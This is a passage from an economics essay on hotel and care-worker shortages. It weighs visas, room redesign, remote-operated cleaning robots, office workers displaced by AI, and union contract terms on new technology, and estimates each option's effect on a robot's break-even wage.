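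In March 2024 Japan's government capped this visa at 135,000 care workers over five years. At the end of 2024, about 44,000 care workers held the visa. Officials expect the country to be short of 570,000 carers by 2040, and even the full 135,000 would fill only about a quarter of that gap. Many would also leave after five years, and Japan has to compete for carers with other ageing countries.

The United States has no equivalent visa for year-round hotel work. Hotels can use the H-2B visa for seasonal jobs if they show they can't find American workers, but a city hotel that is busy all year usually doesn't qualify. The law allows 66,000 of these visas a year across all industries, and the government has recently allowed up to about 65,000 more. Landscaping companies take many of them. Resorts also hire foreign students on summer visas. An employer can sponsor a room attendant for permanent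 residence, but the category for less-skilled workers has at most 10,000 places a year, including family members, and applicants often wait for years.

More immigration seems to help care homes. David Grabowski, Jonathan Gruber and Brian McGarry found that in areas where immigration increased, American nursing homes had more staff, particularly full-time staff, and residents' health improved. A government can issue more visas within months, so the main obstacle is that voters may object. The Bracero evidence suggests that immigration would also reduce employers' reasons to automate.

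### Rooms that take less time to clean

Owners can redesign rooms so they take less work to clean. A walk-in shower has less surface to scrub than a bath with a screen, and a wall-mounted toilet leaves the floor clear for a mop. Refillable soap dispensers reduce restocking. Hard floors and beds with enough space underneath would let an ordinary robot vacuum reach more of the room. Autor described the same approach in factories, where the workplace is arranged to suit the machines.

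In the 1980s, the French budget chain Formule 1 left private bathrooms out of its rooms and gave guests shared toilets and showers that washed themselves after use. The cleaning equipment was built into the bathroom, so it didn't need mechanical hands or cameras. But most guests won't accept shared toilets, and fitting the same equipment in every room would cost far more.

Smaller changes can still be worthwhile. Suppose a new design saves three minutes per clean in a room that staff clean 300 times a year. At the median wage plus 30 percent, that time is worth about $330 a year. Ten years of those savings, discounted at 8 percent, are worth roughly $2,200 per room today. Few owners would tear out a bathroom for that sum, but many who were already renovating could afford to choose a design that is quicker to clean.

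There is little public evidence on how much time these changes save. HP Hotels, an American operator, uses an app to time cleaning by floor area, flooring, bedding and amenities, according to CoStar News. A hotel could use such records to find which features take the most labour, provided it also checks that rooms cleaned faster are just as clean.

### Robots with operators abroad

Robots could also let employers hire people in poorer countries without bringing them to the hotel. Human Progress reports that robots made by Telexistence restock drinks in the back rooms of more than 300 Tokyo convenience stores, while staff in Manila watch them around the clock. When a robot drops a can, an operator may put on a virtual-reality headset and use joysticks to recover the can.

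The Manila company, Astro Robotics, has about 60 people on this work. They step in about 4 percent of the time and earn $250 to $315 a month, according to Slashdot's *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run By Workers in the Philippines*. That is less than $2 an hour for a 160-hour month. A 2022 advertisement for robot pilots in Japan, described by SoraNews24 (2022), offered at least 1,450 yen an hour, or roughly $1,500 to $1,800 a month for the same hours, depending on the exchange rate.

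Pay differences this large could overturn the earlier conclusion about full-time operators. Suppose an operator abroad costs $4 an hour, about twice the Manila wage, and controls one of the example robots all day. That is less than the $6.50 an hour for a fifth of an American supervisor's time, so the break-even wage falls from $36 to $31. The hotel would use more human labour than before, but most of it would be in Manila. If the robot took three times as long as an attendant instead of twice, the break-even wage would be $47.

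Distance makes scrubbing by remote control difficult. Manila is about 11,000 kilometres from San Francisco, so a signal through optical fibre needs at least a tenth of a second for the round trip. In that time a brush moving at 10 centimetres a second travels one centimetre. With the stiff robot arm described earlier, pressing one centimetre too far adds 100 newtons of force. The robot would therefore have to control its own pressure while the operator chose what to clean. Operators would also see guests' belongings, and someone in the hotel would still have to free stuck robots and redo failed rooms.

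Tokyo's stockroom robots handle similar bottles and cans in places customers don't enter, so a hotel would probably need much more than 4 percent human control. Still, remote work could be a stage on the way to automation. Slashdot reports that Filipino workers are also training AI systems meant to eliminate the need for human operators. If those systems succeed, the work that moved to Manila will later be automated.

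### Displaced office workers

AI could also ease shortages without automating housekeeping. If software replaces clerks and customer service staff, some of them will look for work that software can't do. Autor and Dorn described a similar movement into services after 1980. With more applicants, hotels could fill vacancies without raising pay, so robots would save them less money.

This could matter even if few office workers moved into cleaning. The United States has about 18 million office and administrative workers. If 5 percent lost their jobs and one in ten of those looked for cleaning work, 90,000 people would be competing for jobs in an occupation that employs about 860,000. The hotel in the earlier example, with three vacancies at $17 an hour, would need only three more local people to accept that wage.

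There are good reasons to expect a smaller effect. An office worker in her fifties may not be able to lift mattresses all day, and one with savings or a working partner may wait for another desk job. Autor, Dorn and Gordon Hanson found that when Chinese imports closed American factories in the 2000s, many people in the worst-hit areas stopped working instead of moving to growing industries. Unemployed office workers also travel less, which would reduce hotels' need for attendants. On the other hand, if AI made most people richer, they might take more holidays and pay for more care, raising demand for the same workers.

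The evidence that people are moving from office work to service jobs is weak. Using American payroll records, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in 2025 that employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI, while young people's employment as health aides had grown. But they compared totals for each occupation, so the new aides may not be people who left office jobs or would otherwise have taken them. Hotels and restaurants had a smaller share of jobs open in July 2026 than a year earlier. More applicants could explain this, but so could weaker hiring by restaurants. White-collar vacancies also rose in October, which is evidence against such a move.

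### What union contracts say about new technology

A union contract may affect how soon a hotel can use robots and what it owes the people they replace. The union UNITE HERE began winning such terms before the current wave of AI. Marriott workers went on strike partly over a housekeeping app that a union spokeswoman called "a wild-goose chase", and won a contract that required 165 days' notice of new technology, according to Fortune.

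In 2023 the Culinary Union negotiated stronger terms on technology in Las Vegas. MGM must give six months' notice, involve the union in choosing prototypes and vendors, and offer training to affected workers. Anyone it lays off because of technology receives $2,000 per year of service, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *MGM workers cast 99 percent of votes for Culinary union contract* (2023). Caesars agreed to similar notice for AI and robots, along with retraining, severance pay and continued benefits, as Bloomberg Government's *Las Vegas Union Scores AI, Daily Cleaning Wins in Caesars Pact* (2023) reports. Wynn must also bargain over technology that tracks workers' movements.

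Ted Pappageorge, the Culinary Union's leader, said that an AI system may have no effect on jobs when a hotel first installs it but may eliminate some later, as it learns. The union quotes him as saying that the contract would apply then too. A robot that a hotel bought to help short-staffed attendants could therefore trigger severance payments after a software update.

New York's agreement gives the union more power to delay new machines. The previous contract let hotels introduce technology without the union's consent. The new one, which runs from July 2026 to June 2034, requires 120 days' notice and bargaining before any change, according to the Hotel and Gaming Trades Council's *Enhanced job security*.

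The Las Vegas severance terms would add only modestly to a robot's cost. Each of the example robots saves about two hours of an attendant's time a day, so four would replace one eight-hour job. An attendant with ten years' service would receive $20,000, or $5,000 per robot. Spreading that over the robot's three-year life raises the break-even wage from $36 to about $38 an hour. The hotel could avoid the payment by retraining the attendant for another job or by waiting for people to leave and not replacing them. If the jobs are already vacant, the hotel may not owe anyone severance.

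Advance notice costs a hotel little when a robot barely pays for itself, and the hotel may benefit from waiting a few months if prices are falling. Open-ended bargaining is a bigger risk because the hotel can't be sure when it will be able to use the machine, or on what terms. An employer could reasonably object that such delays hold back equipment that would reduce the strain on attendants' backs. The union could answer that attendants are the best people to spot a badly designed machine before the hotel buys 25 of them.
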